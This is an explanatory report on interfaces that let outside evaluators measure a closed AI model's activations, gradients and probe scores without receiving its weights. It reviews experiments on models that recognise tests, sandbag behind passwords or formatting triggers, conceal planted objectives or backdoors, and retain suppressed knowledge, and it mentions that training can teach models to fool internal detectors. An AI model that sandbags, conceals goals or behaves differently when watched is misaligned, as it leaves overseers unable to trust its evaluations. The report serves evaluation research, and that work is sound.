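# Instrumentation interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without its weights

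## What is an instrumentation interface?

An instrumentation interface is a defined set of requests that lets an outside evaluator measure what happens inside an AI model without receiving its weights, the learned numbers that define the model. An evaluator might request the model's average internal state over five hundred prompts, or a score for how much one word of a prompt contributed to the answer. The analysis runs wherever the model is, and the evaluator receives the result. The company that owns the model keeps the weights, which would give anyone with the code to run them a working copy of the model.

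The company is the provider, and the evaluator may be a government institute, a commercial auditor or a university group. Such an interface is mainly useful for closed models, which RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, defines as those that people can reach only through controlled channels such as a chat product or an application programming interface (API). An API lets one program send requests to another. Anybody can download an open-weight model and measure whatever they like, so it needs no special arrangement. With closed models, evaluators usually get an API through which they send prompts and read answers, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), an event page from an organisation that builds software for studying private data. An instrumentation interface would add a channel for measurements.

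### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, and following a single prompt through one shows what there is to measure. The example from here on is an invented model of realistic size. It has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, so the file is 140 gigabytes. It has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Before a model can process the prompt "Water boils at a temperature of", software cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. A short common word is usually one token, and a longer one may be several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The model then looks up each token in a table that holds a list of 8,192 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. That list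 is the token's embedding, and its length is the model's "width". The table alone contains about a billion weights (128,000 entries × 8,192 numbers).

The embeddings now pass through the 80 layers in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers at "of" come to reflect the fact that the sentence is about water and boiling. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part replaces what was there before. Each computes a new list of 8,192 numbers and adds it to the old one, so that after one layer

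x′ = x + a + m,

where x is the list that entered the layer, a is the attention part's contribution and m the perceptron's. This running sum is the residual stream. It carries everything that one layer passes on to the next, which makes it a natural place to take a reading.

The numbers in the residual stream are activations, as are the intermediate values inside each layer. The model uses the same weights for every prompt but computes new activations each time. In the example model, each layer has roughly 850 million weights, while the residual stream after one layer, for one token, is only 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes.

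After the last layer the model multiplies the final list at "of" by another large table of weights and gets 128,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If "100" has a logit one point higher than "212", the model gives it e, or about 2.7, times the probability. A sampling rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Someone who reads only the text sees "100" and would have to run the prompt many times to find out how close "212" came. Someone who sees the log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ, knows at once.

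The same machinery can also work backwards from an output number, such as the log-probability of "212", to compute the rate at which it would change if any earlier number changed slightly. These rates are called gradients. Developers use them in training to decide how to adjust each weight, but an evaluator can compute them without changing the weights. There is one gradient for each of the 70 billion weights. Gradients with respect to the embeddings come to only 8,192 numbers per token, and they indicate which parts of the prompt the answer depended on.

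### Four levels of access

The usual terms for how much of a model an evaluator can see come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from software testing. With black-box access, evaluators design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as embeddings, some activations or sampling probabilities, and the amount varies widely. White-box access is full access, which includes the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper calls the form of grey-box access closest to this "de facto white-box access", in which evaluators can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. It treats access to documents, training data and source code separately, as "outside-the-box"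 access, because an evaluator could have extensive access to these and none to the model, or the reverse.

In principle, de facto white-box access permits almost everything that full white-box access does. Casper and colleagues list the techniques possible at each level, and both levels allow the same techniques that work on the model itself: gradient-guided attacks, attacks that alter activations directly, the study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning. The only difference in their list is that full access also allows copying the parameters.

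An instrumentation interface with a fixed list of requests gives evaluators grey-box access. If the list doesn't include fine-tuning, for example, they cannot fine-tune the model. As the list grows, and especially if evaluators may submit their own analysis code, the arrangement approaches de facto white-box access. Somebody still has to control what information leaves the system, because without restrictions an evaluator could run a program that prints out the weights.

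For the example model, the four ways of reaching it compare as follows.

| Way in | What the evaluator gets | Amount of data | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text API | The chosen token | About 17 bits per token | Black-box |
| API with log-probabilities | A value for each candidate token, or only for the likeliest few | Up to 256 kilobytes per token | Grey-box |
| Instrumentation interface | The agreed measurement, such as a score from a probe | From 2 bytes per request upwards, depending on the list | Grey-box, approaching de facto white-box |
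| Download of the weights | The model | 140 gigabytes, once | White-box |

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as deception, from activations. It reduces thousands of numbers to one. Raw residual-stream readings from all 80 layers, by contrast, take up about 1.3 megabytes per token. An evaluator who collected them for 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would receive as many bytes as the weights occupy.

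A measurement's size in bytes is only a rough guide to how much it reveals about the model, and so is whether it contains any weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless to share, while some quantities computed from weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct parameters.

The boundaries between the levels are partly a matter of convention. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same scheme but counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and treats fine-tuning as white-box only when it uses a custom training objective. Readers therefore learn little from a provider's statement that it gave "grey-box access" unless they also know which requests the evaluator could make.

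### What each side wants to protect

Evaluators want internal measurements because some problems may never appear in the text a model produces. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the 2026 paper with the most explicit proposal for an instrumentation interface, gives as examples suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried and failed to remove. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is most concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness may not appear in the model's written reasoning, and Apollo argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with it.

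Providers most obviously fear theft of the weights, but they also keep many other details secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post for the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, note that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Bucknall and Trager explain that disclosing a model's size might matter because it gives other developers a target to aim for. By that standard, all four figures that describe the example model would be trade secrets. An interface that returned a single raw residual-stream reading would disclose one of them, the width, because anyone could count the numbers in the reading.

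Researchers have long disagreed about whether an interface can avoid revealing a model's architecture. One researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager thought that some internal representations were well enough understood for an outsider to map where a computation happens without seeing the actual values. Another replied that any such scheme would necessarily reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and sizes of the model's components. Each view holds for some requests. A probe score averaged over a thousand prompts need not reveal the model's width, but a layer-by-layer map reveals the number of layers unless the provider merges or relabels them, which removes some of the detail that makes the map useful.

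Evaluators also need privacy, because a provider that sees the test questions could prepare the model for them. According to Google DeepMind (2026), evaluations have traditionally required either the evaluator to hand over the prompts or the provider to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) focuses mainly on the evaluator's privacy, arguing that results are hard to trust without it. Internal measurements arguably make the problem worse, because a probe for deception reveals exactly which internal pattern the evaluator is relying on, whereas a list of chemistry questions reveals only the subject under test.

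### How the idea developed

The idea grew out of a debate about how to release models. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a third option besides publishing a model or withholding it, which was to let people use it through controlled, arm's-length interactions. A file of weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without owning a copy. Releasing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produced text, because they worried about offensive output. Users couldn't run the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Access to a tool is easier to limit, and the owner can withdraw it later.

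Shevlane's chapter was mostly about users and misuse, but briefly mentioned that academics might run interpretability tests, which examine how a model works internally, on an otherwise private model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the chapter, Shevlane turned this into a research question: how much of a model's internal functioning can a developer expose without letting an attacker steal the model? Shevlane suggested an arrangement like those for health records, where researchers submit code and get back results.

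Bucknall and Trager then asked what researchers would need. They examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, 9 studied open-weight models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. In listing the forms that access can take, Bucknall and Trager also observed that researchers can measure something without seeing it, which is the idea behind instrumentation interfaces. A researcher can train a probe on activations without viewing their values, and can set part of a model to zero to see what changes without knowing what was there before. Even so, the core of the "research API" they recommended was cautious. It consisted of logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better information about each model, and did not include reading or changing activations.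 Interpretability looked immature in 2023, and one interviewee said that it still needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way".

A year later, Casper and colleagues named the stronger goal and described one way to reach it, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. They also expected auditors and providers to disagree over particular requests, and suggested a process in which a provider could object and a third party would decide. They called making such an API comprehensive, flexible and secure at once an open research problem.

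More concrete designs came from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, where Alejandro Tlaie Boria worked on evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the proposal as letting an evaluator capture activations, steer the model by changing its internal representations, compute gradients with respect to the input and see how the model routes tokens among its "experts", the specialised sub-networks in some models. Egress controls would restrict and monitor what the evaluator takes out of the protected environment. Pour Demain has since tried parts of the proposal on an open-weight model of about 744 billion parameters, using an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

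*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the component the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface and defines it as a standardised layer that exposes "analytical signals without revealing raw parameters". The paper combines this layer with hardware that keeps the computation confidential and a governed process for releasing results. It describes the hardware as ready for production, and the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that still needs to be implemented and empirically validated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

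## What do internal signals show that outputs do not?

The argument for giving evaluators internal measurements starts from the ways in which a model's answers can mislead. It has four premises:

1. A model can recognise a test, and may behave better during it than in ordinary use.
2. A model can do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
3. A model can keep knowledge that its training suppressed but did not remove.
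4. Internal measurements can reveal these problems when the model's answers do not.

The first three give evaluators a reason to distrust a clean result, but not yet a reason to want activations, because internal measurements could also mislead, or a method that needs fewer resources could work as well. Researchers have to test separately whether activations help, using models in which they planted hidden problems. Several groups have done so since 2025. Their results support activations less than one would expect from the argument, and fine-tuning has the better record.

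A simpler argument for deeper access applies even if the model is not deceptive. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) add in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour an evaluator finds with prompts is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

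### Models that notice tests

Evaluation awareness has become a leading argument for deeper access, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes it at length. A model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. Evaluators have mostly looked for evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where models sometimes remark that a scenario looks like a test.

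Reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

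Apollo's most direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from a project with OpenAI on the o3 model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed test-aware passages from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Anthropic inhibited the internal representations linked to being tested in two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

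Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how readily a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it does not. Donnelly and colleagues describe another study in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Apollo advises evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. That assumption goes beyond the evidence about current models, but it is easier to defend as a precaution because an evaluator who cannot measure the effect cannot rule it out.

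Apollo asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a provider suppresses test awareness internally for its own evaluations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations. An ordinary API does not allow such edits, but an instrumentation interface could allow them without returning any internal measurement.

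### Detecting awareness that a model does not state

Activations are most useful for detecting what a model's outputs leave out. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which used probes and a tool that translates activations into words. The analysis found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated this awareness in 0.8%. But nobody knew in which cases the model had really recognised the test, so the number of correct detections is unknown.

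Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran into the same difficulty with six open-weight models. They built a probe for each model and measured how well it separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts. They used the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model had at least one layer where the AUC exceeded 0.7. But the probe scores did not predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than that of a random direction. The probes may have detected awareness that the models did not express, or some other difference between benchmark questions and everyday chat.

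To settle such questions, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for each prompt. On a standard multiple-choice exam, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the instructions said this was not an evaluation.

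The team then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Across four datasets, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661. The best reading from the Jacobian Lens, which converts activations into the words they make more likely, reached 0.717, and the best from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. On one of the datasets, none of the three was distinguishable from chance. Each figure comes from the best of many variants, so it overstates how well the method performs.

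This is a poor result for checking individual conversations, though it comes from only one model. The symbol mostly tracked exam-like formatting and did not track suspicion about a user's intentions, which matters more in safety tests. The researchers also built all their tools on the original model and applied them to the altered one, so the activations may contain more than these tools could extract.

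An evaluator may learn more from changing a model's activations than from reading them. One of the probe directions was useless as a detector, with a median AUC of 0.485, but adding it to the activations during a run raised the symbol's rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. Heidari and colleagues also found that their probe directions could make models talk more about being tested, even though the probe scores had not predicted when models would do so.

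### Models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, tested sandbagging detection as a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify the two that were sandbagging. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, it performed at its full ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had made them confusing: one overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded to look larger.

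In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or use gradients. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and ran probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

The probes had pointed to Cedar. Their scores were high across many tasks, higher than on an honest reference model, and a later check showed that they were lower when the researchers supplied the password. The activations contained a correct warning that the transcripts lacked. The blue team understandably did not rely on it, because the same probes reacted to double negatives and did not work at all on Oak. This team had the weights of every model and could examine the probes freely. An evaluator who received only a probe score through an interface would have had even less reason to trust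 it.

The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. The team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly judged one model to be honest. But it ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges and wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five. When the researchers ran the missing test afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

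Fine-tuning removed sandbagging more reliably than it showed which models were doing it, because some honest models improved too, including one that gained 10 points on a difficult science test. Charnock and colleagues expect broader access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Here it reduced both somewhat, but two honest models were still under suspicion at the end.

The game involved only one blue team and a few models, so it cannot supply reliable error rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags without being trained to. The rules also favoured the blue team by barring the red team from training its models to fool internal detectors. Earlier research showed that such training can work, which weakens Apollo's argument that activations are harder to suppress than outputs, at least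 where a provider has trained against the probe.

### Hidden objectives, loyalties and secrets

Finding a hidden objective is harder in one way, because the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early contest in which four teams with different access to a model searched it for a planted objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show how much access to the internals helped. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search thousands of times.

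Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

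The most useful tools were black-box. In one, the model continued raw text outside the usual chat format. In another, it wrote the user's side of the conversation. In a third, called prefilling, the agent chose the first words of the model's answer. When a helper model generated many varied inputs for these tools, the success rate rose to 58.0% for continuing raw text, 53.2% for writing the user's side and 51.6% for prefilling.

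Tools that used activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The worst tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steering produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

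How much each tool helped varied widely from case to case. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, which the agent noticed in 1 of 16 attempts through chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, or "features", raised that to 8 by showing features about AI governance. With prefilling by the helper model, the agent noticed the scepticism in 15 attempts. Another group praised everything Anthropic's researchers did, and no activation tool helped the agent find that.

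Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. Its autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and the agent saw this but kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Agents also neglected tools or focused on noise. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence.

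The comparison partly reflects how much engineering went into each tool. Without the helper model, the three black-box techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Not every outsider can use them, either. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, count writing part of the user's turn as black-box but note that it requires more than standard API access. A provider could allow these requests without exposing any activations.

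Cywiński and colleagues trained models to know a secret, such as the user's gender, and deny knowing it. They then gave a smaller model clues for guessing the secret. Clues from activations helped, while clues extracted the same way from the original model, before this training, mostly did not, so the signal came from the secret. But prefilling and writing the user's turn succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings, and activations fell short of that. The researchers' explanation is that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. Evaluators who want to read hidden knowledge from activations therefore need prompts that make the model use it.

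An earlier draft of the same research made activation methods look much stronger on one type of model. The researchers had trained that model only on material related to its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret in general. When they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, much of the advantage disappeared.

Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only under a narrow condition, are the hardest to find by prompting. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extremist users to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. Five standard black-box techniques never detected this, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behavior. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best detection rate was 17%. By contrast, a language model that read samples of the training data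 picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as those examples became rarer.

The experiment did not test activations. It shows that prompts can fail and that training data can help, but an instrumentation interface does not normally provide training data. Lamerton and Roger mention earlier work in which simple probes detected planted backdoors, but say it is unclear whether this result holds for models trained to escape detection.

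### Knowledge that training only suppressed

Che and colleagues found the clearest advantage for deeper access. They studied "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, producing 64 versions, and added one from other researchers. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the activations or weights.

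The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who could only use prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. Within 16 training steps, on at most 128 examples, it recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model generally usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the model, because one step can teach very little. Some of the training text came from biology papers, though, so fine-tuning may have taught the model part of what it seemed to recover.

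The success of altering activations on a given model correlated with the success of prompt attacks, which helps an evaluator estimate how well the model would resist untried prompts. Fine-tuning gave a more cautious estimate, because the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. All 65 models derive from the same small model, and larger models may behave differently.

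The most informative measurement for both sandbagging and suppressed knowledge is therefore an ordinary test score taken after a little fine-tuning. An interface that returned activations but did not allow fine-tuning would not support this measurement. The table lists the claims an evaluator might want to check and the signals relevant to each.

| Claim about the model | Most useful signal so far | What activations have added | Strength of the evidence |
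|---|---|---|---|
| It hides a capability | Rise in test score after fine-tuning on one correct answer | Probes pointed to one of two sandbaggers but also gave false alarms | Moderate: the method worked on both sandbaggers, but some honest models improved too (Taylor and colleagues) |
| It has a backdoor or other planted behaviour | Training data, if available; otherwise many varied prompts, including prefilled answers | Small gains on easier models and losses on harder ones | Weak for activations (Sheshadri and colleagues); no test on narrow loyalties |
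| It retains suppressed knowledge | Test score after brief fine-tuning | Altering them helps to predict the success of prompt attacks | Strong, but from one 8-billion-parameter model (Che and colleagues) |
| It recognises tests | Change in behaviour after editing its reasoning or steering its activations | Probes separate test prompts from ordinary ones on average, but not reliably case by case | Mixed, both on detection (Donnelly and colleagues) and on how much awareness changes behaviour |

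## What can activations, averages and probe scores tell an evaluator?

The researchers who ran those auditing experiments could compute whatever they wanted from their models' activations. An evaluator who works through an interface gets only what it returns, so what they can learn depends largely on which signals the two sides agree on. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each through the example model, for a total of 500,000 tokens.

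| Signal | Question it answers | Size for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, all 80 layers | What is the model's state after every layer? | 655 GB |
| Raw activations, one layer | What is its state at one depth? | 8.2 GB |
| Mean and covariance, one layer | What is the typical state, and how does it vary? | 134 MB, of which the mean is 33 KB |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, one layer | Which recognisable concepts are active on each token? | About 200 MB |
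| Expert-routing counts | Which parts of the model process these prompts? | About 20 KB |
| Scores from one probe | How strongly is one property present on each token? | 2 MB |
| Text descriptions, one per prompt | What might the model be representing? | About 1 MB |

### Raw activations

The richest signal is the residual stream, the list x of 8,192 numbers at each token after each layer. For the whole evaluation this comes to 655 GB, more than four times the size of the weights. An evaluator who has these numbers can compute averages, train probes and look for features, and can use them months later to study questions that nobody thought of at the time.

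Most analyses need much less. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders, probes for hallucination and several other techniques that work with information about individual layers. The best layer is often somewhat past the middle. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got their best single-layer results at 62% of the model's depth, and slightly better results from five neighbouring layers. In the example model, 62% depth is about layer 50, and one layer's activations take up 8.2 GB.

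Even with the full 655 GB of activations, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model used a piece of information. The activations may encode that a user is a teenager even if this has no effect on the answer. To find out, the evaluator has to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Means and covariances

The simplest way to shrink the data is to average it. For N tokens, the mean is

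μ = (1/N) Σₜ xₜ,

which is 8,192 numbers however many tokens went in. Evaluators mostly use means to compare sets of prompts. If μ₁ is the mean over deceptive answers and μ₀ the mean over honest ones, the difference μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in activation space that can serve as a crude probe for deception.

The covariance records how the 8,192 numbers vary together:

Σ = (1/N) Σₜ (xₜ − μ)(xₜ − μ)ᵀ.

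This is a symmetric table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it has about 33.6 million distinct entries, which take up 134 MB at 4 bytes each.

From the mean μ and covariance Σ of a set of activations, an evaluator can work out the average and spread of any linear probe's scores without making another request, even if the probe was invented after the evaluation. If the probe gives a token with activation x the score s = w·x + b, the scores have mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. Given the statistics for two labelled sets of prompts, the evaluator can also construct a probe without seeing any individual activations, using the classical formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is here the average of the two covariances. The inverse exists only if there are more than about 8,192 readings. With fewer, the usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

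### What averaging hides

Means and covariances don't record which token produced which reading, and the mean is especially bad at showing rare events. For example, a feature's strength might average 0 on ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, but reach 50 on the one token in 10,000 where something alarming happens. This would raise the mean by only 50/10,000, or 0.005. An unimportant increase of 0.005 in every token's reading would raise the mean by the same amount.

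In 500,000 tokens there are 50 alarming ones. If the ordinary readings follow a normal distribution, the possible summaries change as follows.

| Summary of the feature's strength | Without the rare event | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.12 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| Maximum | About 4.7 | About 50 |
| Number of tokens above 10 | 0 | 50 |

The change in the mean is about 3.5 times the sampling error, so a statistician who knew exactly where to look could detect it. In practice, a slight difference in topic between two sets of prompts could easily shift the mean by more. The standard deviation is more sensitive to the change because it squares the readings, which gives large values more weight.

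A percentile misses anything rarer than its cut-off. In this example, 500 tokens lie above the 99.9th percentile and only 50 of them are alarming, so the percentile hardly changes. The maximum reveals the event, but a single meaningless spike would also raise it. The maximum also rises with the length of the text, even if nothing unusual happens. For ordinary tokens in this example, it averages about 3.0 over 500 tokens and 4.7 over 500,000. Counting the tokens above a threshold shows how often the event occurs, provided someone chose a sensible threshold beforehand.

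A 20-bin histogram avoids most of these problems and takes up only 80 bytes. It would show the 50 tokens at the far end. To investigate them, the evaluator would still need to know which prompts they came from.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Measuring a feature's strength presupposes that somebody has found the feature. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of them at once by learning to describe each activation as a sum of a few standard directions. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature,

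f = ReLU(Wx + c),

where W and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. For the example model, an autoencoder might have 65,536 features with about 100 active on a typical token. Sending the number and strength of each active feature, at 2 bytes apiece, takes 400 bytes per token instead of 16 KB.

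Features let an evaluator discover a concept without naming it in advance. In the AuditBench experiments, for example, features about AI governance helped an agent notice a model's scepticism about regulation. A probe would have helped only if somebody had already suspected this scepticism and trained a probe to detect it.

The signal omits the reconstruction error and any concept for which the autoencoder has no feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that these gaps can be unpredictable. They add that it can be difficult for a person or a model to work out what each feature means, which is usually done by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. An evaluator who learns that the "deception" feature was active therefore needs to see the examples used to label it. Training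 an autoencoder requires many activations, so the provider of a closed model would normally have to do it and would influence which concepts the evaluator can see.

The feature data would shrink further if the autoencoder worked on averages over each turn of conversation, like the turn-averaged sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). But averaging risks diluting a concept that is active on only a few tokens.

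### Expert-routing counts

Some models divide the perceptron in each layer into many experts. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert from the activation x and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. The routing count for an expert is the number of tokens it received:

nₑ = number of tokens t for which expert e is among the top k.

The example model has no experts, but a version with 64 in each layer would have 5,120 counts. They would take up about 20 KB however many prompts the evaluator ran.

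Routing counts can show that a model processes two kinds of prompt differently. If each token goes to two of 64 experts and the load is even, each expert receives 3.1% of the tokens. Suppose one expert received 9% of the tokens in questions about nerve agents but only 3% in questions about pesticides. The evaluator would know that the model routes the two sets of questions differently, but not why, since formatting or language could also affect the routing. The counts also omit what the experts compute, and training does not normally make an expert correspond to a concept people would recognise. AuditBench could not test whether routing counts help auditors, because it used Llama 3.3, which has no experts.

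### How to train a probe

A linear probe takes the opposite approach to a sparse autoencoder: somebody decides what to look for and supplies examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers labelled each training prompt as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), ran it through the model and recorded the activations at a middle layer. They then adjusted the weights w and the constant b so that the probability

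p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

came as close as possible to the labels. For a linear probe on a whole prompt, x is the average over its tokens. "Close" here means a low cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Finally, they used separate data to choose a threshold above which the probe flags a prompt. For the example model, the finished probe would consist of only 8,193 numbers.

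A probe's accuracy is meaningful only on data it wasn't trained on. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 500 training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. A second probe trained on shuffled labels is therefore a useful control, because it shows how well the method appears to do when the labels are unrelated to the prompts.

A probe score measures only an activation's position along the single direction w, so two very different activations can get the same score. The score also does not show what the probe reacted to, which is why double negatives looked like deception in the sandbagging game.

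### Combining scores across a prompt

A probe that judges whole prompts must combine information from many tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some of the prompts were almost entirely ordinary code with a harmful request inserted.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
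| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
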